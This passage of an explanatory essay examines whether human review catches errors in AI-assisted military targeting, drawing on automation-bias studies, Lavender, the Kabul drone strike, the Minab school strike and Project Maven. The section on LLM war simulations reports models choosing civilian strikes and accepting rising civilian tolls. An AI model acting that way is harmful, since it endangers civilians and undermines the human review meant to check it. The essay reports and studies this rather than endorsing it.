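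The cadets were still much harder to mislead. They also took into account how thoroughly the adviser had supposedly been tested, as a competent reviewer should. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when it had undergone extensive testing as when it was still in testing, while the comparison group barely responded to the difference. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the cadets' results but acknowledge that they can't prove this, because the cadets also did better in the practice rounds, had volunteered, and took the test three years after the public did, when AI had become more familiar.

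The experiment also measured only one kind of automation bias, following a wrong recommendation. It couldn't measure the other kind, failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, a targeting officer might never ask about a school the software didn't flag.

Military training seems to protect people less from being swayed by an adviser on moral questions than on visual ones. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 American cadets who worked for three months with an adviser, a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. Afterwards the cadets faced an imaginary war in which saving more civilians meant losing more soldiers, and more lives overall. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answers. The robot and the human were almost equally persuasive. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians,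 and 28 of the 30 changed again.

About half of those 30 ended with the view they started with. The study had no group without an adviser, so some cadets might have changed their minds just because someone asked them twice. But officers who can be persuaded one way and then back could end up with whichever view they heard last. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing values at the same time.

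Experience helps reviewers resist wrong suggestions, but the best evidence for this comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among the very experienced.

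Laboratory participants are also usually alert. In a test of undersea threat detection, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* found that automatic cues didn't improve alert participants' performance. With the cues, tired participants detected threats about as well as they had before they were tired, but they became more confident in their false alarms. An officer at the end of a night shift may therefore feel surer about a mistake and be less likely to ask for a second opinion.

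None of these experiments tested serving officers on real target files. Machine advice has influenced students, cadets and medical specialists, so it very likely influences officers too. The size of the effect is much less certain, because it ranged from a few per cent to a majority of cases depending on the task. Officers have better training and more at stake than Holbrook's participants, but they also face fatigue, pressure from superiors and systems that are usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

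It also matters whether reviewers form a judgement before they see the machine's advice. In all the military experiments, people recorded their own judgement first. A reviewer whose screen already shows "hostile" skips that step. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the machine's recommendation appears, a method that reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. This would take more time per target, but would also leave a record of how often reviewers changed their minds to match the machine.

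### When a language model writes the plan

Armed forces are now trying out large language models for choosing between courses of action, which is harder than identifying an aircraft because it has no single right answer. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes 90 crisis simulations in which three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, acted for warring states and chose targets. All three chose some civilian targets. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.5 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 fewer than one. The average score for the civilian toll that the models accepted rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

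These were general-purpose models without military adaptation, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the numbers are weak evidence about what a headquarters would use today. The difference between models probably matters more, because whoever buys the model partly determines how many unlawful proposals the reviewer will have to catch. According to *WARBENCH* (2026), researchers have mostly judged such systems by tactical success, so a buyer may not know how often a model's proposals are unlawful.

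A plan is also harder to review than a target. An officer can compare a suspected barracks with a photograph, but a list of three options doesn't show what the model left out. Political leaders deciding whether to go to war would face the same problem. They may have days rather than minutes, but more time won't give them independent information if every briefing draws on the same model. One remedy is to have a separate staff draft its own options before anyone sees the model's.

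### Lavender

The best-known account of inadequate review concerns Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects in the first weeks of the war, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

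By this account, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and knew that Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list of 37,000, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that the target was a man would have caught any women among them, but not male civilians. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours.

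The Israeli army denied this. It said it didn't use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal definitions. The officers were anonymous, and the army has not published the records that could settle the matter.

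Later accounts also differ. An article in Just Security repeats reports that operators often treated the recommendations as if they were human decisions. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, think the early claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept.

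That correction would partly clear the reviewers of blame, but it wouldn't show that review worked. If commanders had decided that a 10 per cent error rate was acceptable, a reviewer who followed the rules would have approved most of the mistakes even with half an hour to check each name. The choice of threshold, made before any reviewer saw a target, would have been the most important decision.

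### The Patriot shootings and the Vincennes

Air defence crews had this problem long before AI. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, wasn't working.

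The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they had no independent information. A British inquiry found that they had trained to react quickly and trust the system, but that their training hadn't prepared them to recognise false alarms. The battery also lacked proper communications with its headquarters, which might have known about the aircraft. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

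Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. An official American review in 2005 criticised the Patriot's heavily automated operation and called for more human oversight and control.

Operators can also do harm by rejecting a machine's correct output. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, didn't believe it. A general rule that reviewers should distrust machines would therefore be no better than a rule that they should trust them. In both cases the crew needed a quick way to check whether the system was right.

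### Rules that require human judgement

The main American policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version did not require a person to approve each attack, and it allowed new kinds of autonomous weapons after senior officials had reviewed them.

President Trump updated the directive in 2026. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that his memorandum calls for "rigorous oversight" but doesn't specify who should provide it or how. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that the update would increase the danger to civilians. In July, Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) still described the phrase about human judgement as existing policy. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects, in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous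 Weapons* (2026), that nobody has defined the phrase and that the department can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

The vagueness has a purpose, because defending a ship against missiles calls for a different amount of judgement than striking a house, and a single rule might be too strict for one and too loose for the other. But the standard mentions neither time nor information, so a reviewer with 20 seconds and one with 29 minutes could both satisfy it. The directive also concentrates on autonomous weapons, while most current systems only recommend targets. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a House draft of the annual defence bill would make the Pentagon write guidelines for systems that recommend targets too.

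A separate bill from July 2026, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, goes further. For its first five years, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that isn't AI. This is more useful than another requirement for a human in the loop, because it gives the reviewer something to compare with the AI's output. A commander could still comply by consulting an old database that contained the same mistake. The bill also exempts missile defence, so it might not cover a Patriot battery like those of 2003.

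Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This appears to have been the hearing on military AI and human rights that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, announced that summer. The witnesses' warning went beyond the usual argument about whether a person should be present.

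States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty whose members decide by consensus. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing law was enough.

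The 128 member states instead gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for "meaningful human control". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but a few opponents can block one under the consensus rule.

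A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover decision-support systems, since a person formally makes the decision. But Kahn and colleagues quote a May 2025 negotiating draft that would have states take measures to detect and reduce automation bias. If the final text required states to test reviewers and report the results, that would do more than including the word "meaningful".

### Better decisions or someone to blame

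Defenders of human review can point out that humans and programs tend to fail for different reasons. Ten models may all mistake a farm tool for a rifle, while someone who grew up on a farm would recognise it at once. The officers who checked the radar sites in 1979 didn't need to understand the faulty software. Most of the West Point cadets ignored bad advice even with only seconds to look. Review also slows an attack, which allows time for new information to arrive. A faulty program acting alone could repeat its mistake hundreds of times before anyone noticed.

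Critics reply that armies seldom give reviewers the conditions under which human review works. An officer gets a short deadline and a screen designed by someone else, then signs off on a result that looks like the officer's own judgement. Superiors have blamed operators for system failures before. ARI says that no operator should be reduced to rubber-stamping a machine's recommendations, but an operator can't prevent that by trying harder. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if an organisation instructs people through its official procedures to trust an algorithm too much, the fault lies with the organisation rather than with an individual's bias.

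Some human reviewers examine targets carefully and others approve them with little scrutiny, but a signature doesn't show which happened. An outsider could tell from records of how many targets each reviewer handled per hour, which sources they opened, how often they refused approval, and how many false targets planted as tests they caught. Armed forces could give these records to a parliamentary committee in secret without identifying any targets. Armed forces that don't collect such records have little basis for claiming that human review makes their strikes more accurate.

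A reviewer who sees one target at a time also cannot fix some mistakes. An officer who discovers that a supposed barracks is a school has reason to doubt every other entry from the same database. Reports that officers bypassed warnings about old data before the Minab strike suggest that the response to such a discovery matters a great deal. If the officer can only refuse the target on the screen, the next reviewer will have to discover the same problem again, possibly in 20 seconds.

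## What investigations after a strike can and cannot establish

An investigation after a mistaken strike can show why nobody caught the mistake and whether the same fault threatens other people. It may also be the only way to learn which decisions led to the deaths and who made them. It can't save the people at the target, as an officer who catches the mistake before the strike can.

### The duty to investigate

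The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require states to search for anyone suspected of "grave breaches", the most serious war crimes, and to put them on trial or hand them to a state that will. According to the Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law, states must also investigate other war crimes that their own forces may have committed. No treaty requires a criminal investigation every time civilians die, because an attack can kill civilians without breaking the law.

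The duty to investigate depends on somebody having a reason to suspect a violation. A drone crew may see a roof collapse without seeing who was underneath. If nobody visits the site or takes calls from relatives, the force may never receive the information that would oblige it to investigate, and it can truthfully report that it knows of hardly any civilian deaths. To address this problem, guidelines published in 2019 by the Red Cross and the Geneva Academy ask armed forces to record their operations, report incidents up the chain of command and assess each report promptly. The assessment determines whether a case needs a criminal investigation or an administrative one, which looks for causes and remedies and can lead to discipline but not to prison.

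Just Security's legal analysis of the Minab strike, which Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) quotes, concludes that the law requires a thorough, independent and publicly disclosed investigation. The public disclosure requirement is the most debatable, because the treaties contain no clear rule about it.

The force that carried out a strike usually also investigates it. It has the orders and the video, and it can make its soldiers answer questions. But its investigators are judging colleagues, and the commander who receives their report may be responsible for the operation. Human rights groups and United Nations missions don't have this conflict of interest. They can interview survivors and examine missile fragments, but they can't see the target file or question the officer who approved the strike.

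A court can sometimes check whether the military investigated a strike properly. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights reviewed Germany's investigation of a 2009 air strike near Kunduz, which a German colonel had ordered. The court ruled that Germany had to investigate the deaths effectively, even though they happened in Afghanistan, and that it had done so. The court has no jurisdiction over the United States.

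### Kabul: eight hours of surveillance

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans outside the airport. According to later intelligence reports, the next attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in the city. On 29 August, American analysts saw one at a compound they associated with Islamic State, and drones followed it for about eight hours.

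The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He drove colleagues around, collected a laptop bag and loaded water containers to take home. The drone crew saw a man making several stops, handling a bag like one they associated with the airport bombing, and carefully loading heavy objects. When he pulled into his family's courtyard, a drone fired a Hellfire missile that killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children.

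Almost every observation fitted an aid worker's day about as well as a bomber's, though each seemed to support the others. Suppose the crew starts with a 1 per cent suspicion that a driver is a bomber and makes five observations, each 1.2 times as likely for a bomber as for someone running errands. Together they multiply the odds by about 2.5, which raises the chance that he is a bomber to roughly 2.5 per cent. If the crew's suspicion leads it to treat each observation as three times as likely for a bomber, it multiplies the odds by 243 and puts the chance at 71 per cent.

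After the strike, officers still believed that the car had contained a bomb. They took a large second explosion as evidence, although investigators later thought a gas tank was a more likely cause. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous". On 10 September, The New York Times published an investigation that used security camera footage from Ahmadi's workplace, which showed him filling containers with water. A week later, the Pentagon admitted that it had killed ten civilians and no terrorists.

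The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then reviewed the case. He was outside the command that carried out the strike but within the Defense Department. In November 2021 he blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication, but found no violation of law, including the law of war. He called the strike an "honest mistake". A child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch, but he thought viewers could easily miss the child if they didn't know to look.

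Said's recommendations included a red team in the strike cell, better information sharing, and better checks for civilians. The call for a red team suggests that nobody in the cell had the job of arguing that Ahmadi was innocent. In December the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone.

Said's explanation of the error is convincing, but his legal conclusion is harder to assess. Under the American reading of the law, a belief must be reasonable as well as honest, and outsiders couldn't see most of the evidence he used to judge whether this standard was met. The New York Times had to sue for documents from an earlier military investigation, which it published in January 2023. According to the documents, analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike and concluded within about three hours that it had killed at least three children.

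The crew could have resolved at least some of their doubt. They had eight hours to find out that one of Ahmadi's stops was an aid organisation's office, although they had few people left on the ground who could check. Another look at the video might have been enough to settle who was in the courtyard. But the officers had reason to hurry, since they believed another bomb was on its way to a crowded airport. The planners of the Minab strike, by contrast, had known about their target for years.

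### A school among naval targets

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab occupied a building that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and began calling parents to collect their children. Some parents were still on their way when missiles hit the compound and the school shortly after 11 a.m.

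Amnesty International (2026) found that guided weapons struck the school and 12 structures in the neighbouring Guard compound. Accurate hits on so many separate buildings make a stray missile an unlikely explanation. Weapons experts identified the missile in a video of the attack as an American Tomahawk, which no other country in the war was known to use.

Careful counts of the dead differ slightly. Amnesty's statement of 16 March gave 168 deaths, including more than 100 children. Another version, Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school*, gives 156, including more than 120 children, the same total as the Minab prosecutor's final count in April. Airwars, which has tried to identify each victim, has named 157, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. According to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S.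 strike*, Airwars puts the total number of deaths between 157 and 168 and the number of people injured between 95 and 111.

Other reports cite Iranian state media for a toll of 182 people, 168 of them children and 14 adults. Someone may have repeated an early total of 168 as the number of children. Counting was difficult because the blast left some bodies unrecognisable and Iran shut down the internet that day. The Iranian authorities also used the victims in propaganda, and families feared punishment if they spoke to foreign journalists. None of this casts doubt on the fact that well over 100 children died.

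On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that, according to the preliminary finding of an American military investigation, the United States had carried out the strike and had probably relied on outdated target data. An American official and another person familiar with the targeting confirmed this to The Washington Post, whose story The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried. The Pentagon has still not formally accepted responsibility.

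### The note and the warnings

MIDB, the database American target developers rely on, listed the school as a naval facility. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Congressional auditors criticised its long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and its replacement, MARS, is years late.

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the building had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the tool had no link to the target database, so the information never reached commanders. Officials reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the entry. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative target list.

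Intelligence officers are supposed to check old target records against newer images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, The New York Times reported. Iran's navy hadn't been a priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which focused on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China. That may be why the record went uncorrected in peacetime, but it doesn't explain why nobody checked it before the building became a target.

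The images used for the target were reportedly seven years old, but their age can't fully explain the mistake. A wall had separated the school from the base by late 2016, and sports pitches were visible in 2017, so an analyst who examined a 2019 image without relying on the label could have seen signs of a school.

CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed software alerts that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which relays CNN's account, adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and repeatedly prompted users to re-verify old intelligence. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders had ignored the alerts for "expediency", in a rush to produce targets for the start of the war.

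Nobody outside the military knows how many other targets carried the same warning. If nearly all did, the warning would have done little to make the school stand out, and officers may have become used to dismissing it. That would be a reason to block any target with an old record until a named officer checks it or writes down why there is no time.

Checking the targets could have been feasible. If each check took 15 minutes, 25 analysts could have compared 1,000 targets with recent images in one ten-hour shift. The checks might have taken longer, but planners could have started with the oldest records and with buildings that might contain many people.

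The evidence available so far suggests that the practices failed in different ways:

| Practice | What existed before the strike | What apparently happened |
|---|---|---|
| Corroboration | Satellite images showing a separate school | Absent: nobody compared them effectively with the label |
| Contestability | An analyst's objection from 2019 | Disconnected: it sat in a tool with no link to the target database |
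| Authentication | Alerts that the record was too old | Overridden: commanders reportedly bypassed them |
| Human review | Approval by officers, and optional vetting | Uncertain: officers approved the target, but it is unclear whether anyone vetted it |

The Decoder describes vetting as optional, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. If officers did vet the school, they might have consulted only MIDB and found that everything matched.

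American analysts could have removed all doubt about what the building was, because the school had a website and they could photograph it from space. The deadline was also partly the government's choice. On 18 September, Bloomberg News published the investigation behind that month's widespread reports of a "cascade of preventable failures". American officials told Bloomberg that President Trump had pressed for an overwhelming attack in the last days of February, which left less time to compile targets. They also cited gaps in the information about the site, cuts to civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on technology. The quoted phrase comes from officials whom Bloomberg interviewed, and the Pentagon has not published a finding in those terms.

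At 1:47 p.m., Iranian media began reporting that a school had been hit. The research group Forensic Architecture argues that American forces could have reassessed the site between those reports and later strikes on the area. The reports were specific enough to justify looking at an image of the site before firing again, even though they came from an enemy state and could have been false.

### What part AI played

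Early suspicion fell on artificial intelligence because the United States was using it so heavily. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said Maven had helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, had suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

The people who spoke to Albergotti (2026) for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed humans rather than AI. This fits what is known about the record, since people classified the building as military years before the war and later failed to update the entry. Officials familiar with the preliminary inquiry also called an AI error unlikely, although investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs had contributed.

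But software could have contributed without creating the false label. It may have taken the old entry from MIDB, combined it with other data and put the school higher on the list. It may also have let planners assemble so many targets that they had less time for each one. Investigators would miss both possibilities if they asked only whether a model had mistaken a school for a barracks.

Testing these possibilities would require logs of what Maven displayed and which items officers opened. Investigators could then rerun the same list without Maven's ranking and see whether the school was still among the first day's targets. They could also compare how much time officers spent on each target before and after Maven was introduced. The Pentagon hasn't released such results, so there is better support for blaming humans for the false label than for the failure to catch it.

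AI might also have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts want programs to compare target lists automatically with public maps and send any discrepancies to a person. Such a program might have found the school within seconds if it searched beyond the military's own records. Someone would still have had to act on its warning, and the alerts that commanders reportedly bypassed also came from software. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has tightened its procedures since Minab and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

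Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said he had struggled to find people for it as early as 2017. A shortage of specialists makes automation more attractive but leaves fewer people who can recognize its errors.

### Nine months without a report

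The first two stages of the American military's strike assessments establish whether a weapon hit its intended target and what damage it did. Analysts had completed both within a week of the Minab strike, and their results indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen's July 2026 CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, go through all the relevant images and other intelligence to establish what happened and how it affected the wider operation. The Pentagon hadn't ordered this stage by early July, though three sources told CNN that it almost always follows a noteworthy strike immediately. An American official replied that a separate investigation the Pentagon had announced in March was meant to replace this stage and that the two couldn't run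 at the same time. One of the sources disputed this.

The sources believed the delay happened because senior leaders wanted to avoid another embarrassing assessment. In 2025 the same agency had concluded that American strikes hadn't destroyed Iran's nuclear capabilities, which contradicted Trump's public claims. The White House and Defense Secretary Hegseth were furious, and the agency's director later lost his job. Anonymous officials can't prove a motive, but analysts who remembered that dismissal had reason to be careful about what they wrote.

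A general from outside Central Command led the separate investigation, which gave it some independence. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version of the report in April. That version went to Central Command, whose own operation was under investigation, and Central Command kept it. The official who defended the process said Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved many people.

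Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end". In July about two dozen senators demanded an unclassified account. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg story that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the investigation's report until after 3 November at the earliest, though it had been almost finished for months. The Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing when a congressman introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth on 9 November, one of which cited Minab.

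The delay may have affected ongoing strikes as well as public opinion. CNN's sources said that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with service members and let only a handful of officers see them, while commanders were still launching strikes against Iran. Commanders might have learned from those interviews which other target records to distrust.

Trump said in July that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. He also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated. Forgery is a reasonable worry when images are the only evidence, but the American military had its own records of what it had fired and where. An official told the Associated Press that the military almost immediately had evidence that the site had been hit.

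### What outsiders could establish

In September a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and committed a war crime. It concluded that the school had been the intended point of impact, and that the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had acted recklessly.

These findings need different kinds of evidence. Craters, video and missile fragments can show that a weapon hit where someone aimed it. Recklessness depends on what people knew, and the best evidence of that is in the American files. Even if the officers deliberately aimed at the school building, they could have believed it was part of a naval base.

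Press reports about the bypassed alerts make recklessness more plausible, but they don't establish whether an alert about this building reached the person who approved the strike, or what that person did next. Lawyers criticised the mission's reasoning soon after it reported. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the mission's case, while Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

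Investigators can more easily show that the attackers failed to take feasible precautions, because this doesn't require proof of what any individual was thinking. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reached that conclusion from the reported use of outdated intelligence, and Amnesty reached it from the strike itself and the building's history. Lawfare points out that calling the attack a mistake doesn't excuse it if American forces neglected necessary measures, such as updating their lists of protected sites.

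### Early Maven strikes in Somalia

An investigation of one strike can't show whether AI makes targeting better or worse overall. For that, researchers have to compare many strikes and know which ones used AI. The American military keeps this information secret.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, examines the early use of Project Maven in Somalia. According to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle airbase, where American special forces were stationed. Its first models had trained on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. Airwars reports that civilian harm increased after AI was introduced, and that it found no evidence that the technology had reduced this harm.

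The second of those statements is safer, because harm can increase after a new technology arrives for unrelated reasons. Trump loosened the rules for American strikes in Somalia in March 2017, months before Maven reached the country. The military announced 35 strikes there in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. More strikes will usually harm more people, even if each one is as careful as before. Journalists and human rights groups also began paying more attention to the campaign, so they may have recorded deaths that earlier researchers would have missed.

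Counting harm per strike would solve only part of this problem. Suppose that before adopting Maven, a force carried out 30 strikes and harmed six civilians a year, an average of 0.2 per strike. After adopting it, the force carried out 60 strikes and harmed 15 civilians a year, an average of 0.25. Only 20 of the later strikes used Maven, but outsiders don't know which, so they can't calculate the average for those strikes.

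The public figures are consistent with Maven making strikes either far more dangerous to civilians or somewhat safer. If the 40 strikes without Maven harmed civilians at the old average of 0.2 per strike, they harmed eight people. The 20 Maven strikes then harmed seven, or 0.35 per strike, well above the old average. But if the looser rules had raised harm in the other strikes to 0.3 per strike, those strikes harmed 12 people and the Maven strikes harmed only three, or 0.15 per strike.

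The military could help show whether Maven affected civilian harm by releasing the number of strikes made with and without it and the number of civilians harmed in each group. It could do this without naming any targets. Commanders might have used Maven mainly for difficult targets, which would make it look worse than it was, so researchers would have to compare similar strikes, such as those on vehicles outside towns.

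Shabibi also describes one strike in which Maven's role is known. In October 2019, American special forces raided Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that people watching the area had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A farm worker named Barakat lost an arm, and two of his friends died. Barakat said they had been driving home after work.

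There was a vehicle, so Maven seems to have worked correctly, and a test of its accuracy at spotting vehicles would count this detection as a success. The detection made the men inside a possible target, but it gave the commander no information about whether they were dangerous. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review, opened after NPR investigated. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book, so anyone investigating the case earlier wouldn't have known to ask about it.

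### Assessment after deployment

Additional Protocol I requires its members to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it. A single review isn't enough for software that engineers keep updating and that may be used against a different enemy next year. Some lawyers and researchers want armed forces to repeat the review throughout a system's use, particularly after major updates. Governments that don't count decision-support systems as weapons may not review them at all.

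In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a Foreign Policy in Focus commentary, Brian Hudson objects that when a strike causes grave civilian harm, nothing obliges the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly for what happened. He points out that Maven became a permanent Pentagon programme in March, within weeks of the Minab strike.

A complete pause would be hard to accept during a war, since the enemy wouldn't stop fighting, but the rule could be narrower. After Minab, Central Command could have suspended strikes on every target whose record carried the same warning until an analyst had looked at a recent image of it. This would have slowed the strikes that most resembled the mistake, but not attacks on a missile launcher in open view.

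Waiting for a disaster also means learning only from mistakes that become famous. Auditors would learn more by choosing strikes at random and finding out what each one hit. To tell reliably whether the share of mistaken strikes had doubled from 2 to 4 per cent, they would need roughly 1,100 strikes from before the change and as many from after it. The Somali campaign had far too few strikes for this, but the Iran war had enough. Hudson cites a figure of 13,500 American strikes, almost all of which Maven supported.

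Because Maven supported nearly every strike, auditors would have few strikes without it for comparison. They could still compare strikes that used different versions of the software, or strikes on targets with old records and those with recent ones. But they can do this only if the military decides in advance to keep the necessary data, and if someone is responsible for establishing what happened to the people at the strike sites.

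### The missing offices and the missing file

The Pentagon used to have more people studying civilian harm. In late 2022, at Congress's direction, it created the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to help the armed forces prevent and study such harm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut the centre heavily. Wes Bryant, who led its assessments of civilian harm, told the Associated Press that the cuts ended its work updating no-strike lists, which record hospitals, schools and other protected sites.

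By stopping the centre's work, the Pentagon removed one of the few remaining chances to correct Minab's entry and lost people who could have helped to investigate the strike afterwards. But the centre might not have reached the entry in time. The analyst's note had failed to reach the target database in 2019, long before Hegseth took office, and Bryant said that people at the Pentagon already knew the no-strike list was out of date. The evidence therefore supports a more limited claim than that of a former Pentagon official, who called the strike a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

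Much of what the public knows about Minab comes from officials who spoke anonymously. Some were probably defending their own organisations; an intelligence official, for example, has a reason to emphasise what commanders ignored. Nobody outside the government can yet say who bypassed the alerts, whether that person saw one for the school, or whether anyone vetted the target. The public also doesn't know whether Central Command's new checks have found other schools on its lists.

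The military could answer most of these questions without revealing much about how it gathers intelligence. In April 2016, less than seven months after an American gunship attacked the hospital in Kunduz, the Pentagon released a report of more than 3,000 pages with the secret passages blacked out. More than nine months after the Minab strike, it has released nothing comparable.

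## Who can be held responsible, and for what

Even if a complete file on the Minab strike identified everyone who handled the school's record, from the person who first classified the building to the officer who approved the attack, people could still disagree about which of them deserved blame. Some philosophers think that nobody may deserve blame when software has done part of the work.

### The responsibility gap

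Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which argues that it is unfair to blame the maker or user of a machine that keeps learning after its release. People usually blame a machine's maker or user because that person could predict and control what the machine would do. For example, a factory owner who removes the guard from a saw can foresee the injury. But a program that keeps learning changes the rules it works by, so neither its maker nor its user can fully predict what it will do.

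Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied the argument to autonomous weapons. Suppose such a weapon attacks soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers built it to make choices they hadn't specified, and they may have warned that it could choose badly. The commander who launched it didn't choose those victims. Punishing the weapon would be pointless, since it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for each killing, and concludes that armies shouldn't use these weapons.

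Decision-support systems may still leave a responsibility gap, even though a person makes the final choice. Devitt (2022) argues that people are blameworthy only if they understand the situation, can intervene and are free to decide. Someone with poor information escapes blame unless they kept themselves uninformed. The analyst in Airwars's fictional strike had three minutes, no translator and a score whose meaning was unknown, and might well escape blame on these grounds.

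The usual reply is that whoever chooses to deploy a system is responsible for what it does. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, calls worries about an accountability gap overblown. Before relying on a targeting system, a commander should know how well it tells civilians from fighters, how often its data is updated, and whether it holds back when a target is ambiguous. A commander who doesn't know enough to be confident of using it lawfully must not use it. Unpredictability is therefore a reason for caution, and it is a poor excuse for any harm that follows because the commander chose to deploy the system.

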